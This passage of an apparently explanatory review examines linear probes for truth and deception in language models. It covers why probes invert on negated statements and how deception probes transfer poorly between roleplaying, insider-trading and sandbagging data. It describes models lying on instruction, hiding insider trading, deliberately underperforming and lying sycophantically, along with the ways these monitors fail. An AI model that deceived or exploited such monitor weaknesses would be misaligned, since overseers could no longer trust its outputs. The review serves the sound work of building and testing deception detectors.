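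From layer 4 onwards, the probes trained on cities ranked held-out affirmative statements almost perfectly. In layers 4 to 10, they had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, so they scored nearly every false negation above nearly every true one. With 478 balanced test statements, an uninformative probe would have an AUROC within about 0.03 of 0.5 most of the time. In the middle layers, the probes ranked negated statements correctly as well.

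The probes were trained on affirmative statements about many of the cities in the negated test set. This overlap can push a score below chance, as the section on small datasets explained. But the overlap is the same at every layer, so it cannot explain why the AUROC is near 0 at layer 7 and high in the middle layers. The probes also scored almost perfectly on held-out affirmative statements, so they had learned much more than individual sentences.

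Poulis and colleagues conclude that probes on early layers may capture surface features, such as polarity, instead of truth. Polarity alone cannot explain the result, because the training statements are all affirmative and a feature that only marked the presence of "not" would have the same value for true and false statements. The probe must use a feature that differs between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" and stays much the same when "not" is added. The obvious candidate is a match between city and country, and another is the probability of the final word. The two are hard to distinguish with these datasets because a matching country is usually also the more probable final word.

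An AUROC near 0 also means that the early activations carry almost complete information about whether the negated statements are true. Reversing the probe's sign would make it nearly perfect on these statements but nearly always wrong on affirmative ones. In these layers, the probe lacks a single direction that works for both.

Transfer at deeper layers extends beyond negation. A probe trained at layer 25 on simple equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had a mean AUROC of 0.96 across cities, neg_cities and a third dataset of paired statements. Its AUROC on neg_cities was therefore at least 0.88, which is what it would be if the probe scored 1.0 on the other two. The training set contained no cities or negations, so the probe had to rely on something correct equations and true sentences share.

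The layer at which a probe starts to transfer may depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for cities and neg_cities became almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. Probes trained on bare statements then lost much of their accuracy at certain layers. The figures for layers 4 to 10 therefore apply to bare statements.

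### The inversion condition at layers 7, 12 and 16

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each of Bürger's two directions explains. These shares allow a rough test of the inversion condition, because neither they nor the condition is calculated from the transfer scores.

If t_G and t_P are at right angles, each explains variance in proportion to its squared length, so the ratio of their shares is p²/g². A probe trained only on affirmative statements should invert when this ratio is above 1. By the cosine formula in the previous section, the cosine of the angle between the affirmative and negated class differences at layer 7 is (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58.

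| Layer | Share explained by t_P | Share explained by t_G | Implied angle | Predicted AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | 126° | Well below 0.5 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 90° | About 0.5 |
| 16 | Smaller than t_G's | Larger than t_P's | Less than 90° | Above 0.5 |

The prediction for layer 7 is correct, because the measured AUROC there is close to 0. The predicted crossover at layer 12 is also consistent with the measurements. The ranking is still reversed at layer 10 but correct in the middle layers, so the AUROC must pass through 0.5 between them. Bürger and colleagues also found that the affirmative direction failed to separate negated statements at layer 12 of the closely related LLaMA3-8B. By layer 16, t_G exceeds t_P, and the condition correctly predicts that probes transfer in the middle of the model.

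The size of the effect at layer 7 is harder to explain than its sign. If noise is equal in all directions, the separation between true and false negated statements should be 0.58 times the separation for affirmative statements, with the order reversed. An AUROC of 0.99 on affirmative statements then implies 0.09 on negated ones, and 0.999 implies 0.04. An AUROC very close to 0 therefore requires an extremely clean separation in the training topic. The nearly perfect scores on cities are consistent with such a separation but do not prove it.

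The variance shares may also understate the reversing component for cities, because they follow Bürger and colleagues' procedure, which averages over topics, while the transfer test used only cities. At layer 7, t_G and t_P together explain less than half of the truth-related variance. Some of the rest probably comes from topic-specific features. If those also reverse under negation, a probe trained on cities would invert more strongly than t_G and t_P alone predict.

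This test is weak because it has numbers for two layers and only an ordering for the third. It would still have failed if t_G had been larger than t_P at layer 7, or smaller than t_P in the middle layers. The progression across layers matches the one Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B.

Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional subspace found by Bürger and colleagues reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. The evidence supports the first claim. The two components are about equally strong at layer 12, so both are easy to see there. But the equation does not require equal strengths. With different values of p and g, it can fit both a layer where t_P dominates and a layer where t_P has almost vanished.

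### Transfer across negation in eight Llama models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failures to the language model rather than the layer. They dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion that the probes were at fault, and argue that some models have no truth direction that is consistent across negation.

They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of Bürger's six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes used logistic regression, difference-in-means, a linear support vector machine and a small neural network. In each language model, they chose one layer by the same criterion as Bürger and colleagues. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

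| Model | Layer (base, chat or instruct version) | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 12, 13 | 0 of 6 in both |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 13, 13 | 4 of 6 in both |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 12, 13 | 4 of 6 in both |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 33 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 33 | 6 of 6 |

The more capable models did better, and from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards the four kinds of probe differed little, which supports the view that the activations matter more than the choice of probe. As a control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and tried to detect true statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes could not construct a truth direction from the wording alone.

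The success criterion is very lenient. It counts an AUROC of 0.51 as a success and 0.49 as a failure, although the two are practically the same. If each topic's AUROC were equally likely to fall above or below 0.5, four or more of the six topics would succeed about a third of the time. All six would fall on a given side only 1.6% of the time, so the results at the two ends of the table are more informative. Llama-2-7B's zero successes therefore suggest some systematic reversal, not just weak probes.

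The test design could explain part of that reversal, because every negated test statement had its affirmative version in training, with the opposite label. This should matter little in a model with a strong truth signal, but in Llama-2-7B, true and false statements were poorly separated on every topic except Spanish translation, so memorised wording could affect the score more. Testing the same probes on negated statements about other topics would remove this problem.

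Model capability also seems to matter in lie detection, a related task. *Did you lie?*, a newer paper, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors improved with model capability when the models had been prompted to lie. Because the paper tested lying and not negation, it shows only that truth-related signals in general may become easier to detect in more capable models.

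### Reconciling the effects of layer and capability

Bao and colleagues' mixed result for Llama-3.1-8B, with four successes and two failures across six topics, may reflect the layers they probed. They used layer 12 of the base model and layer 13 of the instruct model, very near the point where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P to be equally strong. At that point, small differences between topics are enough to decide the outcome. If the AUROC on affirmative statements is 0.999, for example, the AUROC on negated statements is 0.38 when the reversing component is 10% longer than the shared one, and 0.63 when it is 10% shorter. The mixed result is about what one would expect from six topics scattered around the balance point. The same model transfers well on cities at layer 25, so a mixed result at layer 12 does not show that it lacks a consistent truth direction.

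Both findings would be correct if the shared component overtakes the reversing one at a shallower relative depth in more capable models. Bao and colleagues probed most of their models about a third to two-fifths of the way through. A strong model may already have passed the balance point by then, while a weaker one has not. The probe's results would then depend on both the model's capability and the layer chosen.

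Some evidence favours this account over a fixed difference between models. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark's axes for cities and neg_cities align only in later layers. *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that in the chat version of that model, which has 40 layers, probes up to layer 9 transferred poorly between datasets and the best probe was at layer 21. Bao and colleagues used layer 13. Poulis and colleagues found strong transfer among cities, neg_cities and paired statements in all four of their models, including Gemma-2-2b, which has far fewer parameters than Llama-2-7B. A small model can therefore have a truth direction that also works on negated statements, at least for an easy topic.

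Llama-2-7B may still be an exception. It separates true and false statements poorly on most topics, and its activations for number comparisons cluster by individual words, which suggests that the shared component may never become strong enough. If so, Bao and colleagues would be right about this model, and its probes would not transfer whichever layer they were trained on.

Levinstein and Herrmann's results do not fit a simple account based on depth either. They found scores below 50% in the last nine layers of LLaMA-30B, where the shared component should already dominate. The final layers prepare the prediction of the next token, so the truth signal may fade again or change direction there. They also probed the last word instead of the full stop, although their initial tests found little difference between the two. Their statements about facts and companies were more varied than those about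 cities, and their probes were not linear. Any of these factors could matter, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

The most direct test would be to train linear probes on affirmative statements at every layer of all eight Llama models and of LLaMA-30B, then report the AUROC on negated statements from held-out topics, along with g and p for each topic at each layer. If Llama-2-7B's AUROC rises above 0.5 once g exceeds p at some later layer, the models differ mainly in how early that happens. If g never exceeds p, the model lacks a truth direction strong enough to outweigh the effect of negation. If the AUROC stays below 0.5 even where g is larger, the two-component account is incomplete.

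## Deception probes tested on other kinds of deception

There are more possible reasons for a deception probe to rank a new dataset backwards than for a truth probe to invert on negated statements. Negation changes one word of a statement, whereas datasets of deceptive behaviour differ in subject, format, instructions and the meaning of the label, often all at once. The probe may have learned a cue of format or style that relates to deception differently in the two datasets. The new dataset may also define the label differently, or the new context may change how the model represents the same concept.

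The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations when the model was told to be honest or deceptive about factual claims. They then tested the probes in scenarios where the model deceived without such an instruction, for example to hide insider trading, and found AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

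### From roleplaying to sandbagging in five small models

In August 2026, an independent researcher recomputed nine of Apollo's AUROCs from its released scores and matched them exactly. The researcher then used three of Apollo's datasets to run a different test on five smaller open models: Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion.

| Dataset | Situation | Honest replies | Deceptive replies |
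|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | A simple scenario gives the model a chance to lie | 84 | 203 |
| Insider trading | The model, acting as a trader, can hide its use of inside information | 80 | 91 |
| Sandbagging | Instructions tell the model to underperform on some tasks and behave normally on others | 512 | 420 |

The 70B model wrote all the replies, and the smaller models only read them. The researcher averaged each model's activations over the reply at 27.5% of the model's depth, the same relative depth as Apollo's layer 22 of 80. The researcher then trained a logistic regression on one dataset and used it to rank the replies in the others.

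AUROC averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out replies from the training dataset, but only 0.468 over the 30 cross-dataset tests, six per model. Transfer from roleplaying to sandbagging was reversed in every model, with AUROCs of 0.157 for Llama 8B, 0.186 for Gemma 2B, 0.205 for Llama 1B, 0.221 for Llama 3B and 0.273 for Gemma 9B. The other 25 tests averaged 0.52, so this one pairing pulls the overall average below 0.5.

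A misplaced threshold or uneven labels can't explain these results, because AUROC doesn't depend on either. An unrepresentative test set is also very unlikely to be the cause, since the bootstrap standard errors were at most 0.016. However, the five results are not independent, because all the probes were trained on the same 287 roleplaying replies, only 84 of them honest. An accidental feature of those replies could have skewed all five probes in the same way. Training on new roleplaying replies would test this.

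The datasets differ most obviously in format. Roleplaying replies are free-form dialogue, while sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers. The researcher suggests that the probes may have learned style or formatting. Even probes on the 1B model had an AUROC of at least 0.99 when trained and tested on sandbagging, which points to an easy shortcut in that dataset.

But a format that all the sandbagging replies share cannot reverse their ranking by itself. For a reversal, some cue, such as the question's subject or the reply's length, must differ between honest and deceptive sandbagging replies and have the opposite relation to deception in roleplaying. The results are compatible with such a cue but do not identify one.

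These results also do not contradict Apollo's. Apollo tested a much larger model on that model's own replies, and trained its main probe on factual claims, not roleplaying. A small model may represent another model's lie differently from its own. This work was also done by one person and has not been peer reviewed. The roleplaying probe on Llama 8B missed a quality threshold set in advance, with a within-dataset AUROC of 0.9365 against a required 0.94.

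Poor transfer between domains is nonetheless a wider problem for deception probes. Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, tested probes for eight behaviours and found that deception probes lost the most AUROC when the domain changed.

### The same transfer at a deeper layer

A second test of the same transfer found no inversion. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a logistic regression on Apollo's roleplaying data with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that had scored 0.157. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, which is poor but above chance. On two insider-trading datasets it scored 0.706 and 0.874.

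The choice of layer may explain the difference. Yoo and Skapars used layer 15, which earlier work had found best for transfer between domains, whereas 27.5% of the depth of this 32-layer model is about layer 9. In the same model, truth probes trained on affirmative statements gave inverted predictions on negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but transferred correctly in the middle layers. Deception probes may show the same pattern. Apollo's probe worked at the same relative depth in the 70B model, possibly because a more capable model forms general features earlier.

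The two tests also used different data. Yoo and Skapars had 59 honest and 172 deceptive roleplaying replies, and 375 honest and 246 deceptive sandbagging replies, so either the replies or their grades differed between the tests. Testing both layers on the same set of graded replies would show whether depth is responsible.

Yoo and Skapars did find a reversal within layer 15. They reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the roleplaying data varied most. A probe trained on sandbagging in this space had an AUROC of 0.869, so these directions contained the information needed to detect sandbagging. They then trained a probe on roleplaying using only the 14 directions that mattered most to a sandbagging probe. This new probe scored below chance on sandbagging. It had evidently learned signs from the roleplaying data that were wrong for sandbagging along some of those directions.

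Other directions had the right sign. Yoo and Skapars used sandbagging labels to search for a better subset and found about 14 directions on which a probe trained on roleplaying scored 0.832. In the terms used for truth probes, the two kinds of deception have a shared component and a reversing component at this layer. A modest change in the balance between these components, from a different layer or sample of replies, could move the full probe's score across 0.5.

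Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe the roleplaying examples at each end of the directions to find out what the directions represent. Of the five directions with the most weight in the roleplaying probe, three mainly contrasted denial with admission, and the other two mainly reflected tone or manner. A probe that detects denials could work well when characters lie about their misdeeds, but a wrong multiple-choice answer doesn't deny anything. This lends some support to the idea of a stylistic cue. However, the descriptions are based on only eight examples at each end, and Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on the directions to test them.

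### Instructed lies and contradicted beliefs in Gemma 3

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports even lower scores, using four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model and three datasets. In the "instructed" dataset, a system prompt tells the model to answer factual questions honestly or falsely. In the "roleplay" dataset, the model plays characters who deceive. In the "belief" dataset, the model's stated answer contradicts an estimate of what it believes. Probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but 11 of the 24 scores for transfer to a different dataset were below 0.5.

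| Training → test | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed → belief | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Roleplay → belief | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Belief → instructed | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Instructed → roleplay | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Belief → roleplay | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Roleplay → instructed | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |

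With 200 test examples of each label, random guessing would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The score of 0.147 is therefore a clear inversion, while several others are close to chance. Kumar could not test transfer to sandbagging because the filters left at most one usable example per model.

Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. The first row of the table does not show a steady trend, because transfer is reversed at 1B, 4B and 27B but works fairly well at 12B. The probes also came from very different depths, because Kumar used whichever layer worked best on the training data. For the instructed dataset, that layer was 31% of the way through the 1B model and 97% of the way through the 4B model.

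To test whether the choice of layer caused the poor transfer, Kumar retrained the 12B and 27B probes at the best layer for each test dataset. The paper reports that average AUROC fell slightly, from 0.711 to 0.663 at 12B and from 0.602 to 0.574 at 27B, and concludes that the cause is geometry, not a layer mismatch. But the original scores in the table average only 0.575 and 0.418, which would mean retraining raised AUROC by 0.09 and 0.16. Until this discrepancy is explained, the comparison is weak evidence against a layer effect. The 27B belief probe did remain below chance on instructed lies, going from 0.402 to 0.298 after retraining.

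Another of Kumar's experiments suggests that the layer could matter. When the model answered in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's, an instructed-lie probe at layer 27 of the 27B model averaged 0.485. In a later experiment, a probe at layer 34, also trained without these styles, averaged 0.92. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer. However, the 4B model's scores also rose, from 0.76 to 0.91, with no reported change of layer, so something else may have differed.

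Geometry describes the reversal more than it explains it. As with negated statements, a score as low as 0.147 requires a feature whose relation to the label reverses, and an explanation has to identify that feature.

In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive replies in Kumar's data, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The 4B and 27B instructed-lie probes detected both these replies and real lies with AUROCs of at least 0.998. A classifier given only the words of the replies scored between 0.48 and 0.56, so vocabulary does not explain the result. The probes were probably detecting that the model had been told to lie. That cue need not carry over to the belief dataset, where different prompts produce the deception, but Kumar did not test what reversed the probe's sign there.

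### Transfer without inversion

Probes can also transfer well between kinds of deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told on instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it an incentive. At layer 35, the class differences for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, so they shared a substantial component. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception.

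Luikham built both datasets from system prompts that described a scenario and stated a fact, each followed by a question about that fact, so the comparison changed the reason for lying but kept much of the format. The result is consistent with format and style causing some of the failures in other studies, although Luikham also used a much larger model than most of them did.

Poor transfer does not usually invert a probe's predictions. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, five deception probes had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72 on data from outside their training distribution, and every confidence interval lay above 0.5.

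The type of deception only partly predicts which probe will work. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes 16 probes, each aimed at one type, and synthetic test data for each type. The matching probe ranked among the best three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with the 3 expected if the probes were ranked at random.

### When a true statement counts as a lie

An AUROC below 0.5 can also result from how the researcher defines the label. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) took true and false statements from an existing dataset and put them after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues label the true ones as lies. They call this expectation-inverted lying.

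A probe trained on these labels at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored above 0.95 on held-out examples of the same kind but only about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A low score would be expected even if the model represented truth in the same way in both settings, because the probe has learned to give false statements the higher, "honest" score, which counts as an error under the ordinary dataset's labels. By contrast, the truth probes that inverted on negated statements were trained and tested with the same definition of truth.

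But relabelling alone does not explain all the results. If the prompt left the model's truth direction intact, a probe that ranked ordinary statements with an AUROC of 0.95 should score about 0.05 on the inverted labels. Ying and colleagues report about 0.55 for ordinary truth probes on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. If that figure holds for the inverted set alone, the same probes would have an AUROC of 0.45 when scored by literal truth, so their ability to tell true statements from false ones after a dishonest prompt would be close to chance.

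The prompt therefore seems to change the activations as well as the labels. Scoring the ordinary probes against literal truth, with and without the prompt, would separate the two effects. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on both ordinary and inverted examples, so the activations must contain some direction that fits both sets of labels.

Probes trained on four types of ordinary truth transferred weakly to sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, but their predictions did not invert. They scored 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.74 in the base model, which has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant. From this difference, Ying and colleagues infer that the later training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood.

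### Instructions to lie

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements as "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral prompt and 10% under the deceptive one, so it mostly lied as instructed. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer from the activations under all three prompts.

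Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each prompt. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained on that prompt can predict either one equally well by flipping the sign of its weights. Its accuracy therefore cannot show which of the two the model represents, or that a truth direction reversed, despite the paper's title.

They also broke the activations into sparse features, components that are each active on only a small share of inputs. In Llama, the average features under the truthful and deceptive prompts diverged most between about layers 10 and 16, while the truthful and neutral averages stayed close. Some features were active almost exclusively under either the truthful or the deceptive prompt.

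These averages combine true and false statements, so they mainly measure how the prompt shifts all activations, not whether the difference between true and false statements has changed direction. They are therefore evidence that the representation changed, but not that this difference reversed.

A direct test would be to train one probe under the neutral prompt and apply it unchanged under the deceptive prompt, with literal truth as the label. An AUROC near 1 would mean that the truth direction still separates true statements from false ones, while one near 0 would mean that the probe's scores track the instructed answer.

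### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, applied a fixed probe in different contexts. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes–no questions, each followed by "Yes" in one version and "No" in another, and recorded the activation at the answer. A logistic regression trained on general questions learned to separate factual from non-factual answers. They then placed the questions after various conversations and, for each question, subtracted the non-factual answer's score from the factual answer's score. Any shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, so a negative total means that non-factual answers score higher on average.

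They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative on general factual questions, and a similar probe for ethical answers also reversed. The probe may have learned which answer the model ought to give, which is normally the true one. If so, it relied on a spurious cue, like the photograph backgrounds described earlier.

To counter this, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data. The expected answer is then factual in some training examples and non-factual in others, while the definition of a factual answer stays the same. This should largely cancel the cue, as a balanced mixture cancels a reversing component.

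The new probe still inverted when Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which the model appears to endorse the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored factual answers to questions about chakras lower than non-factual ones, but it still scored factual answers higher on general questions. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 99% to 95% on general facts.

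A conversation about whether the model is conscious had the same effect on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). The correct answers to those questions are disputable, so the chakra conversation is the clearer example.

This is the best evidence here for a changed representation, because the questions, answers, labels and probe stayed the same and only the preceding conversation varied. It is less clear whether the model came to represent different claims as true or the probe follows what the model's current role would assert.

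Lampinen and colleagues favour the second reading. When they replayed an argument between two models about consciousness, the margin switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects, so reading strange claims was not enough on its own. A conversation with the model itself had a similar effect to a replayed script.

Training on opposite-day examples may have removed only one form of role-dependence. The probe's training data included no role that changed the answers on one topic but not on general facts. Training on several such roles and testing on a new one would show whether a more stable truth direction exists.

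The effect appeared in most later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12B model, and the 4B model showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations because each needed its own questions, and they have not established how the effect arises. The change is at least partly reversible. When they added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the margin moved back towards the factual answers but did not become positive.

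## Finding and repairing an inverted probe

The right fix for a below-chance score depends on its cause. Moving the threshold does not correct a reversed direction, and collecting more balanced training data does not help if someone coded the labels backwards.

### A diagnostic procedure

The checks below start with the cheapest, and each is easier to interpret once the earlier ones have ruled out their own causes.

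1. Check the label coding. Read a few examples from each dataset next to their labels. If 1 means "true" in one and "lie" in the other, recode and rescore. If the datasets define the label differently, as with true statements that count as lies, score the probe under both definitions.
2. Put an interval on the AUROC. Bootstrap whole facts, not single statements, if the test set rephrases the same fact several times. An interval that includes 0.5 is no evidence of a reversal. If the whole interval is below 0.5, retrain on a few fresh samples of training data. A sign that changes from run to run means that the training data barely determined the direction.
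3. Compare AUROC with accuracy. If AUROC is above 0.5 and accuracy is poor, the threshold is at fault and recalibration should fix it. If AUROC is below 0.5, the ranking is reversed, even if accuracy is close to 50%.
4. Redo the split. Hold out whole entities and keep each statement with its negation, or collect new test statements. If the AUROC rises to about 0.5, the split caused the low score and the probe has learned nothing useful about the label. If it stays low, the probe has learned something that really does point the wrong way.
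5. Score each subgroup separately. If every subgroup has an AUROC above 0.5 but the pooled figure is below it, the subgroups' average scores differ and recentring should help. If only some are below 0.5, the probe inverts those. If all are, the test data as a whole probably differs from the training data in some attribute, and the next step is to find out which.
6. Compute w·δ in each subgroup, on held-out examples. A negative value confirms that the direction is reversed there. If its sign disagrees with the AUROC, a few extreme scores are probably distorting the averages.

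The last step shows why the direction is wrong. With two subgroups, the shared component contributes half the sum of the two values of w·δ, and the reversing component contributes half their difference, majority minus minority. In the earlier worked example with a 90% majority, the values were 4.2 and −2.2, so the shared component contributes 1.0 and the reversing component 3.2. That probe uses the shared component too little, and a more balanced training mixture should repair it. If the shared contribution is close to zero, the next step is to check whether the two class differences point in almost exactly opposite directions, which would leave little shared signal for any linear probe to use.

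The examples must be held-out ones, because memorisation can make w·δ positive on the minority's training examples alone.

The test in which roleplaying probes ranked sandbagging replies backwards reached roughly the fourth step. The next step would be to score the sandbagging replies by subject or length, which might reveal the cue that reverses.

### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

A researcher with several datasets can also train a probe on each one and compare the directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two weight vectors divided by the product of their lengths. In their work on the truthfulness spectrum, Ying and colleagues use a version that takes into account how much the activations vary in each direction:

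cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here Σ is the full covariance of the test activations, including the variation between the two classes. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, so the expression is the correlation between those scores.

The two measures can have opposite signs. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, and two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, which looks like a reversal. Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is 91/109, or 0.83, because the second coordinate, where the probes differ, hardly affects the scores.

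For probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Ying and colleagues found that this measure predicted the AUROC of a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Ordinary cosines were close to zero for most pairs, whether the probe transferred almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99 from definitions to empirical facts) or poorly (0.60 from sycophantic lying to definitions). The activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions, so most of a weight vector has little influence on the scores. In simulations with five kinds of synthetic data, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis version and at most 0.553 for the ordinary one.

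The paper leaves a theoretical account of this fit to future work. The following argument is not from the paper, but it shows what a negative value means when the second probe is a linear discriminant fitted to the test data. Let the labels be balanced and let Σ_W be the covariance within each class. Then w_B = Σ_W⁻¹δ. The full covariance also includes the gap between the class means, so Σ = Σ_W + ¼δδᵀ. Multiplying out gives

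w_AᵀΣw_B = (1 + D²/4)(w_A·δ), where D² = δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ

The first factor is always positive, so the similarity has the same sign as w_A·δ. With Gaussian scores, a negative similarity therefore means probe A ranks the test data backwards.

The same algebra explains why the relationship looks so close to linear. If the discriminant separates the classes almost perfectly, a similarity of c puts probe A's average scores for the two classes 2c/√(1 − c²) within-class standard deviations apart. Similarities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 then correspond to AUROCs of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.97, and their negatives to 0.36, 0.21 and 0.03. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so its similarity should be roughly −0.4.

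The match in sign is exact only for a linear discriminant. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression on the real activations, where the two signs could differ for values close to zero. Anyone who has labels for the test data can just compute the AUROC to diagnose an inverted probe. The similarity is more useful to a researcher who has a probe that works in the new domain but only unlabelled activations from it, because Σ and the two weight vectors then require no new labels.

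### Orthogonal directions predict chance

When a probe transfers poorly to another task, its direction is more often unrelated to that task's probe direction than opposite to it. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a language model had answered a question correctly. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and their main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exceptions included the probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and NQ, which had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred between the two datasets.

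They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. For most pairs of tasks, the coordinates that the two probes used overlapped by less than 15%.

When w and δ are nearly orthogonal, w·δ is close to zero, so the probe should score close to chance rather than well below it. Reversing the sign can repair an inverted probe, because its direction separates the new classes but has the wrong sign. It won't help a nearly orthogonal probe, whose direction doesn't separate them.

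But Azizian and colleagues measured these angles with the ordinary cosine, which had a correlation of only 0.59 with the loss of AUROC in their data. Ying and colleagues attribute this moderate correlation to the measure. A low cosine is weak evidence that two tasks share no truth direction. The transfer scores are better evidence, and they fell substantially for most pairs of tasks.

### Training on both polarities, and TTPD

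The obvious repair for a probe that fails on negated statements is to train it on some. When Bürger and colleagues added negated statements to a training set of affirmative statements about cities, the new direction worked on negated statements too. It was also better at separating true from false statements joined by "and" or "or". Training on the joined statements as well made little further difference.

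Their own method, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), goes further than mixing the data. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the general direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P by least squares, as described earlier.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative statements from negated ones. Its weight vector q is the polarity direction.
3. Reduce each training activation a to two numbers, t_G·a and q·a.
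4. Fit a second logistic regression to those two numbers, with the truth label as the target.

The result is still a linear probe, because its score is a weighted sum of t_G·a and q·a plus a bias. The q term gives negated statements a slightly different threshold from affirmative ones. TTPD discards t_P, the component that reverses, after the first step.

The least-squares step also protects against an unbalanced mixture. Because the fit has separate terms for the two vectors, it in effect estimates the class difference within each polarity and averages the two with equal weight, regardless of how much of the data each polarity makes up. In the worked example, it would recover the direction (1, 0) even with a 90% majority. A small minority makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it towards the majority. If the training set is balanced, the average points the same way as a difference-in-means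 probe, and TTPD's main addition is the polarity term.

Bürger and colleagues trained all the methods on balanced data from LLaMA3-8B. They tested them on topics left out of training and on the clear lies and truthful replies from role-play:

| Method | Unseen topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
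| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

Plain logistic regression did as well as TTPD on unseen topics, so balancing the data probably explains most of the repair there. It did worse than TTPD on the role-play replies, where its accuracy also varied a lot with the sample of training statements. On the clear lies alone, logistic regression averaged 57% accuracy with a standard deviation of 26 points, while TTPD averaged 91% with a standard deviation of 4 points.

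In these scenarios, TTPD correctly classified an average of 82% of the honest replies given despite an incentive to lie. It should have misclassified those replies if it were detecting the incentive and not the lie. This suggests that it detects the lie, but there were only six such replies.

### Training on many domains

Negation is convenient because a researcher can produce the missing subgroup by adding a word. When nobody knows which attribute causes the inversion, researchers can instead train the probe on data that varies in many ways at once.

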